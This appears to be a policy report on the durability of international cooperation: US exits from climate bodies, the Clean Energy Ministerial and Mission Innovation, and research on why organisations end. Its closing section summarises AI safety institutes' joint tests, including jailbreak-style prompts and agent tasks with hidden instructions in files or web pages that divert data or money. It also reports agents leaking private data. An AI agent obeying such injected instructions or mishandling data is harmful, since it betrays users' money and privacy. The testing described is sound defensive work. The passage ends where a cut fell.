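Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and it took effect a year later. On 7 January 2026 he ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, including the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty that underlies the Paris Agreement. In his first term he had decided not to leave the UNFCCC. Scientific American's *Why Trump's Abrupt Exit from Pivotal Climate Treaty Matters* reported that the United States had been the first industrialised country to join the treaty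 and would be the only country ever to leave it. The exit takes effect one year after formal notice.

Rejoining the Paris Agreement would be harder this time, because a country must belong to the UNFCCC to belong to Paris. The US Senate approved the UNFCCC unanimously in 1992, and lawyers disagree on whether a later president could rejoin it without another vote. Rejoining CEM or MI would not raise this question, because no legislature ratified them.

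The full list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) does not include CEM, MI or the IEA. The United States could still withdraw from them, since Trump wrote in the same order that his review of further findings "remains ongoing".

In mid-January 2026, about a week after the order, the IEA named the United States among the 24 MI members that had approved moving the secretariat to Paris. The governments had presumably agreed to the move some time before, so the listing is weak evidence that the White House had reviewed MI and chosen to keep it.

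The evidence on CEM is somewhat better. The Clean Energy Ministerial's *Who we are* page lists a US deputy assistant secretary of energy on the steering committee. The page uses the new name of South Korea's energy ministry, so it was updated after October 2025. But not every entry is current, since it also lists a British department abolished in 2023.

### Geothermal energy and bottled gas

The United States kept its seat in CEM and announced two new workstreams at the Busan ministerial in August 2025. Japan and Saudi Arabia joined it in the one on geothermal energy, and India and Saudi Arabia joined it in the one on cooking fuels.

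Less than a year earlier, the US government had described its role very differently. The US Department of Energy's *Leading the Charge to Net-Zero through the Clean Energy Ministerial* (2024) described both forums as coalitions for reaching net-zero emissions. The United States then co-led more than a dozen of their projects, on subjects including hydrogen, heavy industry, carbon dioxide removal and equality in the energy workforce.

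The geothermal workstream fits CEM's original mission well, but the reasons given for supporting it have changed since 2010. Next-generation geothermal plants use drilling methods from the oil and gas industry to reach hot rock in places without natural hot springs, and they emit very little carbon dioxide. CEM's *GeoFuture Initiative* page cites an IEA estimate that the world could have 800 gigawatts of this capacity by 2050. The page presents geothermal as affordable, reliable and secure, and does not mention emissions.

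Cooking fuel is a harder case. According to the Clean Energy Ministerial's *Fueling Lives* page, 2.1 billion people lack clean ways to cook. They burn wood, charcoal or dung, and the smoke causes millions of early deaths a year. The workstream aims to attract investment in cleaner fuels, "especially LPG" (liquefied petroleum gas), a fossil fuel sold in bottles. The United States is the world's largest exporter of LPG. Press Portal's *United States and African Partners Unite at CEM16 to Accelerate Global Access* (2025), an industry press release, announced that speakers at the American event in Busan would include the head of the African Energy Chamber and the chief executive of Petredec, which ships and trades LPG.

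Clean cooking was already on the international agenda before Trump's return, however. In May 2024, the IEA held a summit on clean cooking in Africa, where governments and companies pledged $2.2 billion (IEA, 2026). Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Commission took part in the US roundtable in Busan, according to the Clean Energy Ministerial. Replacing wood with gas saves lives, and it may reduce warming where people cut down forests for fuel. The Corporate Council on Africa (2025) reported that participants at another event with African partners, a month after the Busan roundtable, described LPG as a crucial step but not a long-term end point.

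The United States stayed in CEM, but the purpose of its membership changed from cutting emissions to expanding energy supply and finding markets for American fuel and drilling expertise. Some of the staff may well be the same, since both workstreams list contact addresses at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, known as the National Renewable Energy Laboratory until the US government renamed it in December 2025.

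CEM as a whole has changed much less. In Busan, seven members, including China, India and the European Union but not the United States, endorsed a declaration on sustainable lifestyles. The heavy industry workstream admitted Ethiopia, Spain and Uganda in 2026, bringing it to 15 countries. A partnership on modernising power systems met in Brussels in June 2026 and agreed unanimously to continue under Brazil and India. The renamed US laboratory had coordinated the partnership's work for years, but CEM's account of the decision does not mention the United States among the engaged countries. Other members seem to have been willing to take over work that the United States no longer wanted to lead.

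### Whether governments spare technical bodies

A government that rejects emission limits may not leave technical bodies alone, even though they cost little and restrict nobody. The order of January 2026 covers the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which gives governments data and advice, and the International Solar Alliance, which India and France lead and which was conceived at the Paris conference where MI began. It also covers the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and a forum of highway research laboratories. According to DW, the list includes two more technical bodies, the Colombo Plan Council in Asia and a science centre in Ukraine that helps to prevent the spread of nuclear and biological weapons.

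The United States meanwhile stayed in the Global Biofuels Alliance, which it leads with India and Brazil, according to BioEnergy Times' *US leaves 66 international bodies, including ISA* (2026). It also took part in setting up the Clean Cooking Alliance as an intergovernmental organisation, and was one of 12 governments at its first meeting in that form in July 2026, as IEA's *Clean Cooking Alliance opens new chapter as an intergovernmental initiative* (2026) reported.

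| Body | Type of cooperation | Main subject | US conduct, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | National emission pledges | Climate | Left in January 2026 |
| UNFCCC | Framework treaty | Climate | President ordered withdrawal |
| Green Climate Fund | Pooled funding | Climate projects in poorer countries | Left and gave up its board seat |
| IRENA | Data and advice | Renewable energy | President ordered withdrawal |
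| International Solar Alliance | Technical help and investment | Solar power | President ordered withdrawal |
| International Energy Forum | Dialogue and data | Mainly oil and gas | President ordered withdrawal |
| Global Biofuels Alliance | Voluntary alliance | Biofuels | Stayed |
| Clean Cooking Alliance | New intergovernmental body | Cooking fuels | Attended the first meeting |
| CEM | Voluntary forum | Mixed | Stayed and started two workstreams |
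| MI | Voluntary forum | Energy research | Still on the list of members |

Subject matter explains most of this table. The administration left bodies devoted to climate, solar power and renewables, and stayed in those where it could promote biofuels or gas. The official reasons are consistent with this. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) describes all 66 bodies as no longer serving American interests, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained of "climate orthodoxy".

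But some cases don't fit. The International Energy Forum brings together producers and consumers of oil and gas, and the study group on lead and zinc concerns mining, both of which the administration supports. Conversely, the United States is still in the IPHE, an intergovernmental partnership on hydrogen, although the previous administration favoured hydrogen. The US report to the IPHE (2026) covers more than 15 months from 21 January 2025, although the partnership had asked for an update on the last six. The United States had probably missed earlier reports and was catching up.

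An informal structure did not protect bodies either. Trump's list includes two voluntary groupings, the 24/7 Carbon-Free Energy Compact and the Freedom Online Coalition. The comparison is also limited because one president made all 66 decisions in one order, so they are not independent observations.

CEM's form probably helped it indirectly. IRENA's statute commits it to renewable energy, and the United States could not have turned it toward bottled gas without the consent of most other members. In CEM, a government that dislikes the existing projects can find two partners and start its own. This makes it easier for members to stay, but it also makes it harder to tell what their membership means.

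CEM also works through energy ministries, which may appeal to governments that distrust climate diplomacy. George David Banks, a climate adviser to Trump in his first term, told E&E News that the UNFCCC tends to isolate climate from the energy and economic officials who have more influence over policy.

### The two halves of Mission Innovation

MI allows a closer comparison because the same governments promised both spending and joint research in the same document, then went through the same events. Most missed the spending pledge by a wide margin, and in 2021 the governments replaced it with a softer one, but the joint research continued.

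The Mission on carbon dioxide removal has the clearest record. In August 2025 it held a ministerial discussion with a CEM workstream as part of a joint campaign to manage a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2030 (Clean Energy Ministerial, *Ministerial roundtable on "Accelerating Carbon Management"*, 2025). In April 2026 the two helped host a conference in Sandefjord, Norway. MI as a whole also joined a June 2026 meeting of IEA-linked research programmes, which had close to 80 participants (IEA, 2026).

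This gives some support to the view that joint work outlasts pledges, but the spending pledge always demanded more of members than the Missions did. Doubling the members' budgets would have cost about $15 billion a year, while a Mission needs a director, some staff and a few conferences. The pledge also set an amount and a 2020 deadline, which members could miss. The Missions' goals are not due until 2030, so a Mission can continue for years before anyone can say it failed.

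Not all the joint projects lasted, either. The eight Innovation Challenges ended with the first phase, although the group on heating and cooling carried on under a new name. Joint research survived because members kept replacing one set of projects with another. The spending pledge might look equally durable if members had been allowed to replace a missed target as easily as a research topic, and in a sense they did replace it in 2021.

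The pledge may have brought in more money than the Missions have. If MI caused even a tenth of the growth in members' research budgets by 2020, it added several hundred million dollars a year. No published figure suggests that the Missions have added as much.

### Which founding members have left

Of the 20 governments that launched MI in 2015, 18 are still on the IEA's list of members. The other two, Indonesia and Mexico, did not sign the 2021 statement that made joint work a condition of membership. Austria, the European Commission, Finland, Morocco, the Netherlands and Spain have joined since the launch, bringing the total to 24.

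Indonesia and Mexico both left Mission Innovation, which asked its members for a spending pledge, but remain in CEM, which never has. The pledge may have contributed to their leaving, though two cases prove little, and both governments may simply have had too few officials for two forums.

CEM's membership has also been stable. The IEA gives the number of members as 29, but its list names South Africa twice and omits the United Arab Emirates. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the second South Africa appears where the Emirates would come alphabetically. If the Emirates is still a member, Belgium is the only one of the 24 governments at the first ministerial in 2010 that no longer is. Russia is still listed, more than four years after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The other members would be very unlikely to admit it today, but it has probably remained because each country chooses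 its own projects, so the others have little to do with it.

### Riyadh in 2026 and Paris in 2027

The most recent shock came in October 2026, when Saudi Arabia was to host both forums' ministerial meetings in Riyadh. On 10 October a missile attack on the city's international airport killed 13 people and wounded more than 300, and another attack the next day killed one more. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility for the first attack. The airport closed, and the two ministerials moved largely online, according to Xinhua's *Riyadh energy congress opens as airport attacks disrupt travel* (2026).

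An oil and energy congress in Riyadh went ahead that Monday, though the heads of ExxonMobil, TotalEnergies, Shell and BP cancelled their trips. The International Energy Forum (2026) also held its ministerial there the day after the first attack, nine months after Trump ordered the United States to leave the forum. Having its headquarters in Riyadh must have made the meeting easier to hold.

CEM and MI had met online before, in September 2020, when Saudi Arabia was also the host. IEA's *Clean Energy Ministerial 11 and Mission Innovation Ministerial 5* describes those meetings, held during the pandemic, as entirely virtual. Meeting online lets a forum keep to its annual schedule, but officials miss the side conversations in which they might find partners for a new project. Early accounts of the 2026 meetings do not name the governments that took part, so it is unclear whether the United States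 did. Its participation would be the best evidence yet of how it regards the forums after the January order, particularly because the American-led workstream on cooking fuels had planned to publish a series of case studies at the Riyadh meeting.

Germany and the IEA plan to host the 2027 meetings together in Paris, where the agency now houses both secretariats. This gives the forums a safe venue and experienced staff, but it also makes them depend on the IEA. In July 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, said the United States would either reform the agency or withdraw from it. Withdrawal would not oblige the United States to leave CEM or MI, but their secretariats could lose the support of a large contributor to the IEA.

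### What survived

Both forums survived the political shocks of 2017 to 2026 as organisations. They met every year, gained members and found hosts for their secretariats. But almost every other body in this history survived too. IRENA, the Solar Alliance and the UN climate talks all continued without American support. The forums' survival is therefore only weak evidence that joint technical work outlasts pledges.

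Contributions are more fragile than the forums themselves. MI's spending pledge did not last beyond its first deadline, and American contributions to both forums now depend on American energy policy. CEM kept going because other members were willing to pay and lead. Nearly 300 people from more than 25 countries attended its officials' meeting in Brussels in June 2026, which suggests that most members still value the work. Attendance is weaker evidence of financial support, and neither forum publishes a full account of what each government contributes.

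CEM's workstreams have also continued to produce output. The hydrogen workstream published its yearly review of the industry in 2026, and the appliance workstream began collecting policies that let air conditioners and heat pumps shift their electricity use to hours of lower demand. Both efforts have survived in large part because the IEA, a permanent agency with its own staff, produces or coordinates them. This history cannot confirm the theoretical argument that useful results might outlive the group that paid for them, because neither forum has dissolved.

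Emission pledges held up better than their reputation suggests. When Trump signed the January 2026 order, no other country had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. By the end of the Belém conference in November 2025, which the United States did not attend, more than 110 governments had submitted new national targets, and China had announced its first target for an absolute cut in emissions. Many of these targets are modest, and some governments will miss them, as most MI members missed theirs.

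Countries now find it difficult to agree on anything further. The next UN climate conference, in Antalya in November 2026, ended without a joint declaration because Germany, the European Union and others would not accept the drafts, according to the German environment ministry's statement *Weltklimakonferenz in Antalya* (BMUKN, 2026). The ministry still reported concrete progress in carrying out existing plans.

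## Larger samples: which international bodies last

Two forums are too few to show whether technical bodies generally last longer than other kinds. Political scientists have tracked several hundred international organisations since 1815 and find that technical bodies do tend to last longer. How much longer depends on what counts as the end of an organisation and which bodies are compared.

### How often organisations end

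*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) lists 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, and records which still existed in 2015. Each had at least three member states, a permanent secretariat or headquarters, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of the organisations (39 percent) had ended, at an average age of 23 years. Governments had dissolved 58, replaced 61 with a successor and merged 40 into other bodies. Another 48 were counted as ended because they had shown no sign of activity for more than ten years.

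Only 47 of the 561 organisations, about 8 percent, ended within ten years of their founding, and about a fifth ended within 20 years. CEM is 16 years old and MI is 11, so if these organisations are a fair guide, most international bodies last at least as long as either forum has so far.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni then estimated how each feature of an organisation changes its risk of ending in any given year, holding the other features constant. Technical and scientific organisations had a risk about 40 percent lower than economic ones. Excluding endings that involved a successor or merger widened the gap to about 53 percent, because governments often move a technical body's work elsewhere when they close it. By this narrower count, security organisations had a risk almost 80 percent higher than economic ones.

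Of the 47 international organisations that existed when the First World War began in 1914, 16 had ended by 1929. These included only two of the 19 technical organisations, but half of the other 28. The bodies that set rules for international post, telegraphy, and weights and measures all survived. However, subject matter was only part of the explanation, because organisations with worldwide membership survived much more often than European ones, and the survivors had on average twice as many members as the organisations that ended.

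A technical subject can also become political. A conference on common railway standards was one of the few European bodies to formally survive the First World War. Armies moved their troops by rail, and France and Germany struggled for control of the conference, which was practically deadlocked from 1914 until it dissolved in 1938.

These results are weaker evidence about climate pledges than they seem. The data groups environmental organisations with those for health, education and human rights in a broader "social" category. When only endings without a successor count, social organisations had a risk of ending about 49 percent lower than economic organisations, and technical ones had a risk about 53 percent lower. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether social and technical organisations differ. Technical bodies clearly outlast security organisations, but this study provides little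 evidence that they outlast environmental ones.

### Staff, members and treaty rules

*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) examined 150 formal organisations between 1815 and 2014. Most were drawn at random from a larger list, in proportion to region and policy field, and a few prominent ones, such as the UN and NATO, were added. By 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced, 9 had become part of another body and 89 survived.

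Staff numbers were the best predictor of death. Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff had a 77 to 89 percent lower risk of dying than smaller ones, depending on the period. Only four large organisations in the sample died. The League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission and the Soviet bloc's economic council died after major upheavals. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, lost out to competition from UNESCO in a fast-changing field.

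Debre and Dijkstra suggest that officials defend their organisation, find compromises between members and look for new tasks when the old ones run out. But governments also hire more staff for organisations they want to keep, and the researchers do not claim to separate the two explanations. The data may also exaggerate the effect. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had failed. The researchers counted an organisation as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, so a forgotten one with 60 employees could have been misclassified.

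CEM and MI have small secretariats, which would put them in the vulnerable group. Their host, the IEA, has several hundred employees and belongs in the durable group. A small forum inside a large agency does not fit either group well, though the host's permanent staff probably give it some protection.

Treaty clauses that let members withdraw, amend the rules or interpret a vague mandate had no detectable effect on survival, although governments often negotiate them to cope with future shocks. Most treaties in the sample contain similar clauses, so there was little variation to study. The ease of leaving CEM is therefore not an obvious reason for its survival. These data do not measure a different kind of flexibility, CEM members' freedom to start their own projects.

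Eilstrup-Sangiovanni estimates that an organisation's yearly risk of ending is about 27 percent lower for every ten additional members, but successful organisations also attract members, which may explain part of the link. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also concludes that organisations open to all states last longer, yet in the regression, restricted membership goes with a lower risk after controlling for whether a body is regional. Nearly all regional bodies restrict their membership, so the regression probably cannot separate the effects of the two.

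### Bodies that still meet but achieve little

An organisation can avoid all of these endings and still do almost nothing. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. About 52 percent were working, 10 percent were effectively dead, and 38 percent were "zombies", which kept an office and did some work but made little progress toward their goals.

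Gray used trade to distinguish living organisations from zombies. A standard model predicts how much two countries will trade from the size of their economies, the distance between them and links such as a common language. Gray counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded at least as much as the model predicted. An active organisation whose members traded less was a zombie. The test is easy to apply across many organisations, but members may trade heavily for reasons unrelated to their organisation. It can also miss useful work outside trade. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, achieved little in trade, then turned to security and built a respected peacekeeping operation.

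A similar test for MI would compare the growth in its members' research spending with the growth expected without MI. MI's first phase is a borderline case by that standard, because spending grew about as fast as earlier trends would have predicted. Regular ministerial meetings would not show whether MI passes the test.

Organisations were more likely to be alive if their officials had real authority and if their secretariat was in a city where people wanted to live. Gray measured a city's appeal by the extra pay that the US State Department gives its staff for hardship there. In 2007 the rate was 20 percent in Lusaka, where one African trade organisation has its headquarters, and zero in Gaborone, which hosts a rival with many of the same members. Paris should be an easy place to recruit good staff for CEM and MI. But CEM's secretariat cannot run its own projects, so it would score poorly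 on authority.

The sample contains no technical organisations, so it cannot show whether they become zombies more or less often than others. Gray's more recent policy brief for the United Nations University describes a method that would work for organisations in any field. It compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record, then sorts the organisation into one of four states: life, stagnation, change, or decline and death.

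### Informal forums

The samples of formal organisations do not include CEM or MI. Neither is based on a treaty, and both began after 2005, when Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's list of new organisations ends. Leaving out informal bodies creates a large gap, because they make up a third of the international organisations now operating, according to *The new terrain of global governance*.

*Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) covers 149 informal bodies, from the Concert of Europe in 1815 to the G20. To qualify, a body had to hold repeated meetings of ministers or other senior representatives without a treaty or a permanent secretariat. By 2017, only 19 of them, or 13 percent, had ended without a replacement. Another 36 had acquired a treaty, a secretariat or both.

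CEM is a borderline case under these rules. A forum still counts as informal if it temporarily borrows administrative help from a treaty organisation, but not if it has a permanent secretariat of its own. CEM's classification therefore depends on how permanent its place at the IEA is. In the data, 21 bodies added a permanent secretariat without signing a treaty, roughly as CEM and MI have done.

The death rate is low partly because most informal bodies are young and have had less time to fail. Those that remain informal are 19 years old on average. Vabulas and Snidal also acknowledge that their list favours groups that leave documents. An informal group that met three times in the 1970s and then stopped could easily be missing.

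Even so, the result fits poorly with the idea that cooperation lasts because its subject is technical. About 57 percent of the informal bodies deal with security or broad political questions, compared with 18 percent of formal organisations. A committee of nuclear exporters has lasted for about half a century without a treaty. Governments seem to keep informal political forums because these forums cost little and require little commitment, which are also two of the main attractions of CEM.

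### Three cases from energy research

Energy research bodies are a closer comparison, because several governments joined more than one of them for the same purpose. The IEA's Technology Collaboration Programmes, the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, and the Carbon Sequestration Leadership Forum all involved joint technical work, and none limited its members' emissions.

| | Technology Collaboration Programmes | Asia-Pacific Partnership | Carbon Sequestration Leadership Forum |
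|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1975 | 2006 | 2003 |
| Subject | About 40 separate research topics | Clean technology in power and heavy industry | Carbon capture and storage |
| Funding | Shared fund, shared tasks or both, decided by each programme | National budgets and companies | National budgets |
| Main sponsor | Many governments, through the IEA | US and Australian leaders | US government |
| Outcome | Still running | Ended in 2011 | Present state uncertain |

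The IEA's members set up the first research programmes after the oil crisis of 1973. Each programme has its own contract and participants, so a government can leave the one on wind power and stay in the one on heat pumps. Participants usually have to seek an extension every five years. The IEA provides a legal framework but does not pay for the research. Members of some programmes pay into a common fund, while in others each country does part of the research at home and shares the results. The sums involved in any single programme are usually small.

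The Asia-Pacific Partnership had much stronger political backing. The United States, Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea launched it in Sydney in January 2006, and Canada joined the following year. Its eight task forces brought officials together with companies in industries such as steel, cement and coal mining. President George W. Bush asked Congress for $52 million for its first full year, and John Howard, the Australian prime minister, promised A$100 million over five years. Both had refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, and many people saw the partnership as their alternative to it.

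Howard lost office in 2007, and Australia's new government ratified Kyoto almost immediately. The Obama administration put its effort into the UN talks, the Major Economies Forum and then CEM. The partnership ended in April 2011, about five years after its launch. Kyoto, the emission pledge it was supposed to improve on, outlasted it. This is only one pair of agreements, but it contradicts the claim that technical work outlasts pledges.

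The Carbon Sequestration Leadership Forum also began under Bush but outlasted his administration, so a sponsor's departure does not always end a technical body. The Obama administration continued to support carbon capture, and members such as Norway, Canada and Saudi Arabia had their own reasons to want it. The forum also required little of its members. Its ministers met in Abu Dhabi in December 2017, and its technical group kept meeting afterwards. CEM has had its own carbon capture workstream since 2018, with much the same purpose, and it is unclear whether the forum still does anything of its own. The usual rule for formal organisations would count a dormant forum of this kind as alive for ten years after its last activity.

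The clearest difference between the three bodies is that the Asia-Pacific Partnership represented one side in a political argument, which gave new governments a reason to close it. Promising to leave a research programme on heat pumps would not help a party win an election. Funding rules alone do not explain the different outcomes, since all three bodies left most of the money in national budgets.

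The comparison is not quite fair, because the IEA's programmes are a group of about 40 bodies, some of which members have closed or merged over the years. A group can last for decades even if few of its original programmes do. CEM is also a group of projects, so its age is weak evidence of how long any one workstream lasts.

### Survivorship bias

Studying only the research programmes that exist today invites survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from cases that lasted while leaving out those that did not. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds this bias in research on NATO, where scholars have written a great deal about why the alliance survived the Cold War but have rarely compared it with alliances that dissolved. Features that surviving organisations share may not explain their survival, because organisations that dissolved may have had them too.

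The bias also affects how one should interpret an organisation's age. In both large samples, the risk of ending is highest in the first few decades and then falls. This may be because organisations become stronger as they gain expertise and governments come to rely on them, but the risk in a group would fall even if no organisation in it became stronger.

Suppose that governments set up 100 organisations. Fifty are sturdy, with a 1 percent chance of ending each year, and fifty are fragile, with a 10 percent chance. The average risk in the first year is 5.5 percent. After 20 years about 41 sturdy organisations remain but only 6 fragile ones, so the average risk has fallen to about 2.2 percent, although no organisation's own risk has changed. A forum that has reached its sixteenth year is therefore more likely than a new one to be sturdy, but it need not have become sturdier with age.

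Age is an even poorer measure of value, since a research programme may close because it has answered its question, while a zombie organisation may meet for decades. Debre and Dijkstra note of their own results that survival is weak evidence of how well an organisation solves the world's problems.

### Organisations and promises

The samples cannot directly test whether technical work outlasts pledges, because the researchers counted organisations, not promises. The UN climate secretariat has several hundred staff and would count as a survivor even if every government abandoned its emissions target. MI counts as one continuous body although its members dropped their promise to double research spending. A direct test would need a list of both pledges and commitments to technical work, recording each one's deadline, how much it demanded and how long governments kept it.

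The data support a narrower claim, that formal technical organisations last longer than security and economic ones and that, when they end, their work is more likely to pass to another body. Large organisations in other fields often pass on legal arrangements or assets too. In *Governance abhors a vacuum*, Dijkstra and colleagues (2023) found that other institutions had taken these over from 21 of 26 major organisations that had ended. The International Institute of Agriculture, for example, helped to shape the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

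On a smaller scale, some of the Asia-Pacific Partnership's work on steel, cement and power plants also continued in this way, in an energy efficiency partnership under CEM with Japan in a leading role. Engineers could keep comparing the efficiency of their steelworks after the leaders who had launched the original partnership left office.

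## The record so far of shared AI safety work between states

Governments began to share work on AI safety only in 2023, so the record is much shorter than in energy. As in energy, they have combined joint technical work with promises. Technical staff test models together and agree on methods, while ministers and companies sign declarations about how they will handle dangerous systems.

### A network of ten members, without China

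Most of the joint technical work goes through AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a network to connect them. Its founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement and might have joined, but the US government announced in September that Kenya would be the last founding member. The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and the United States chaired the meeting.

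China has never belonged to the network. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called it "notable by its absence", because China had attended the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England, a year earlier. Several Chinese institutions set up their own counterpart in February 2025, but the network still has only its original ten members. CEM and MI both include China, so they are more ambitious in this respect. The network's record can show whether friendly governments keep working together, but very little about whether rivals would.

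The American position changed soon after the launch. Raimondo warned in San Francisco that advancing AI as fast as possible, without thinking of the consequences, "isn't the smart thing to do", TIME reported. Two months later Donald Trump returned to office. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and turned it toward crime and national security. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and was told to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now says the aims of American participation are to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter "authoritarian influence" (*International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*,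 2026).

The network changed its own name in December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The United Kingdom coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). The network and its British and American members all dropped the word "safety" from their names within a year. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) had described the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety, whereas the newer statements emphasise measurement, trust and adoption. The new name may matter less than what the members choose to test, since a test of whether a model will help a fraudster is much the same under either description.

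The members have kept meeting, usually alongside a large academic conference that many of their researchers would attend anyway. The Australian Department of Industry lists nine of them, all but Kenya, as attending a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. The latest known meeting was in Seoul in July 2026.

### Eleven million dollars

At the launch, governments and foundations made separate pledges totaling more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as faked images and voices (NIST, *Fact Sheet*, 2024).

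| Source | Pledge |
|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia | $1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI companies and charities | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $0.25 million |

One year of each pledge adds up to $11.27 million, of which governments promised about $7 million. Nobody paid into a common budget. USAID meant the American share to cover training and the use of AI in its partner countries, as well as research on fakes. The Trump administration closed USAID in July 2025, and it is unclear how much of the money the agency had spent by then. Mission Innovation's members declared a baseline of $15 billion a year, more than a thousand times the $11.27 million.

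The network's main resource is staff time, so staying in costs members little money, and a member can cut its contribution without announcing it.

### What the institutes tested together

The network has run three joint testing exercises. In the pilot, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The tests covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages. The institutes knew that the mathematics and reading tests were too easy to reveal much about the model, but they wanted to find out whether three governments' results would match.

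Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore first scored the model at 89.9 percent in mathematics, against 96.4 percent for the Americans, although both teams had shown it the same eight worked examples. The three teams in the exercise exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much the model was allowed to write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

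Debugging could not remove the teams' disagreement on the reading test. The British team scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the Americans at 82.7. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions. Each score was fair, but they measured slightly different things, since a tester may want to know how a model performs with plain instructions or how well it can perform at its best. The institutes suggested reporting the range of scores and agreeing on the method before testing.

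*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test that Singapore led in 2025. The test covered two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to elicit help with violent and non-violent crime, privacy violations and intellectual property theft, or to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the prompts, and a separate AI model and native speakers at each institute marked the replies.

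To compare languages, the institutes had to agree on what counted as an acceptable reply. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models tended to avoid a blunt refusal, and in several other languages they gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. The institutes wrote a common marking guide, refined it as they went, and added a "not applicable" label for replies that fitted no other category. They found safeguards slightly weaker outside English, though generally within 10 to 15 percent of the English results. Safeguards were weakest against trick prompts. Australia and Japan repeated the tests for Mandarin and Japanese to see whether running the models on different systems changed the results.

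The most ambitious exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports its two halves. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of private information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone's data or money elsewhere. A few were vague, such as a request to send a document to a person whose name matched several contacts.

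The stronger agent behaved acceptably in 46 percent of tasks on average across languages, and the weaker one in 23 percent. These figures measure competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not operate its tools. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks ended in an execution failure. The Canadian team, which marked the Farsi results, suspected that agents sometimes resisted hidden instructions in Farsi only because they lacked the skill to follow them, in which case the agents would become less safe as their Farsi improved.

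The British and Australian institutes ran the other half of the exercise, on hacking, with the EU's AI Office, whose part the European Commission describes in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They gave two open models 119 puzzles in which an agent must find hidden text in a practice computer system. All three teams started from the same settings, including ten attempts per puzzle and a cap on how much text the agent could process, and then varied one setting at a time. Doubling the cap hardly raised the success rate. Some failures were the testers' fault. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which ruined four of ten attempts, and a keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's.

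| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Material | What members had to align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Answer extraction, length limits, prompts |
| Languages, 2025 | Singapore; Australia and Japan in part | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Five kinds of harm in ten languages | Translation, marking rules |
| Agents: fraud and leaks, 2025 | Singapore; variations by France and South Korea | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in nine languages | Translated tools, what counts as a pass |
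| Agents: hacking, 2025 | UK, EU, Australia | Two unnamed open models | 119 puzzles | Software, attempts, text limits |

The United States helped to lead the pilot. It sent someone to Vancouver but is not listed as a participant in either of the 2025 exercises. The hacking test still used American software, because CAISI had published its own version of one set of puzzles. This is a small example of a government's earlier work remaining useful to others in a project it had not joined.

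None of the exercises was designed to test whether a particular model was safe enough to release. The institutes said repeatedly that they cared more about method than results, and the models they used are now far behind the best. Some bilateral work has come closer to doing that. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. South Korea and Singapore later tested whether agents leak data in 12 realistic office tasks, and Singapore AISI reported that an agent could finish its task correctly and still mishandle private information. BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* attributed many of the leaks to misunderstood context or invented details rather than malicious intent.

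### From testing to written guidance

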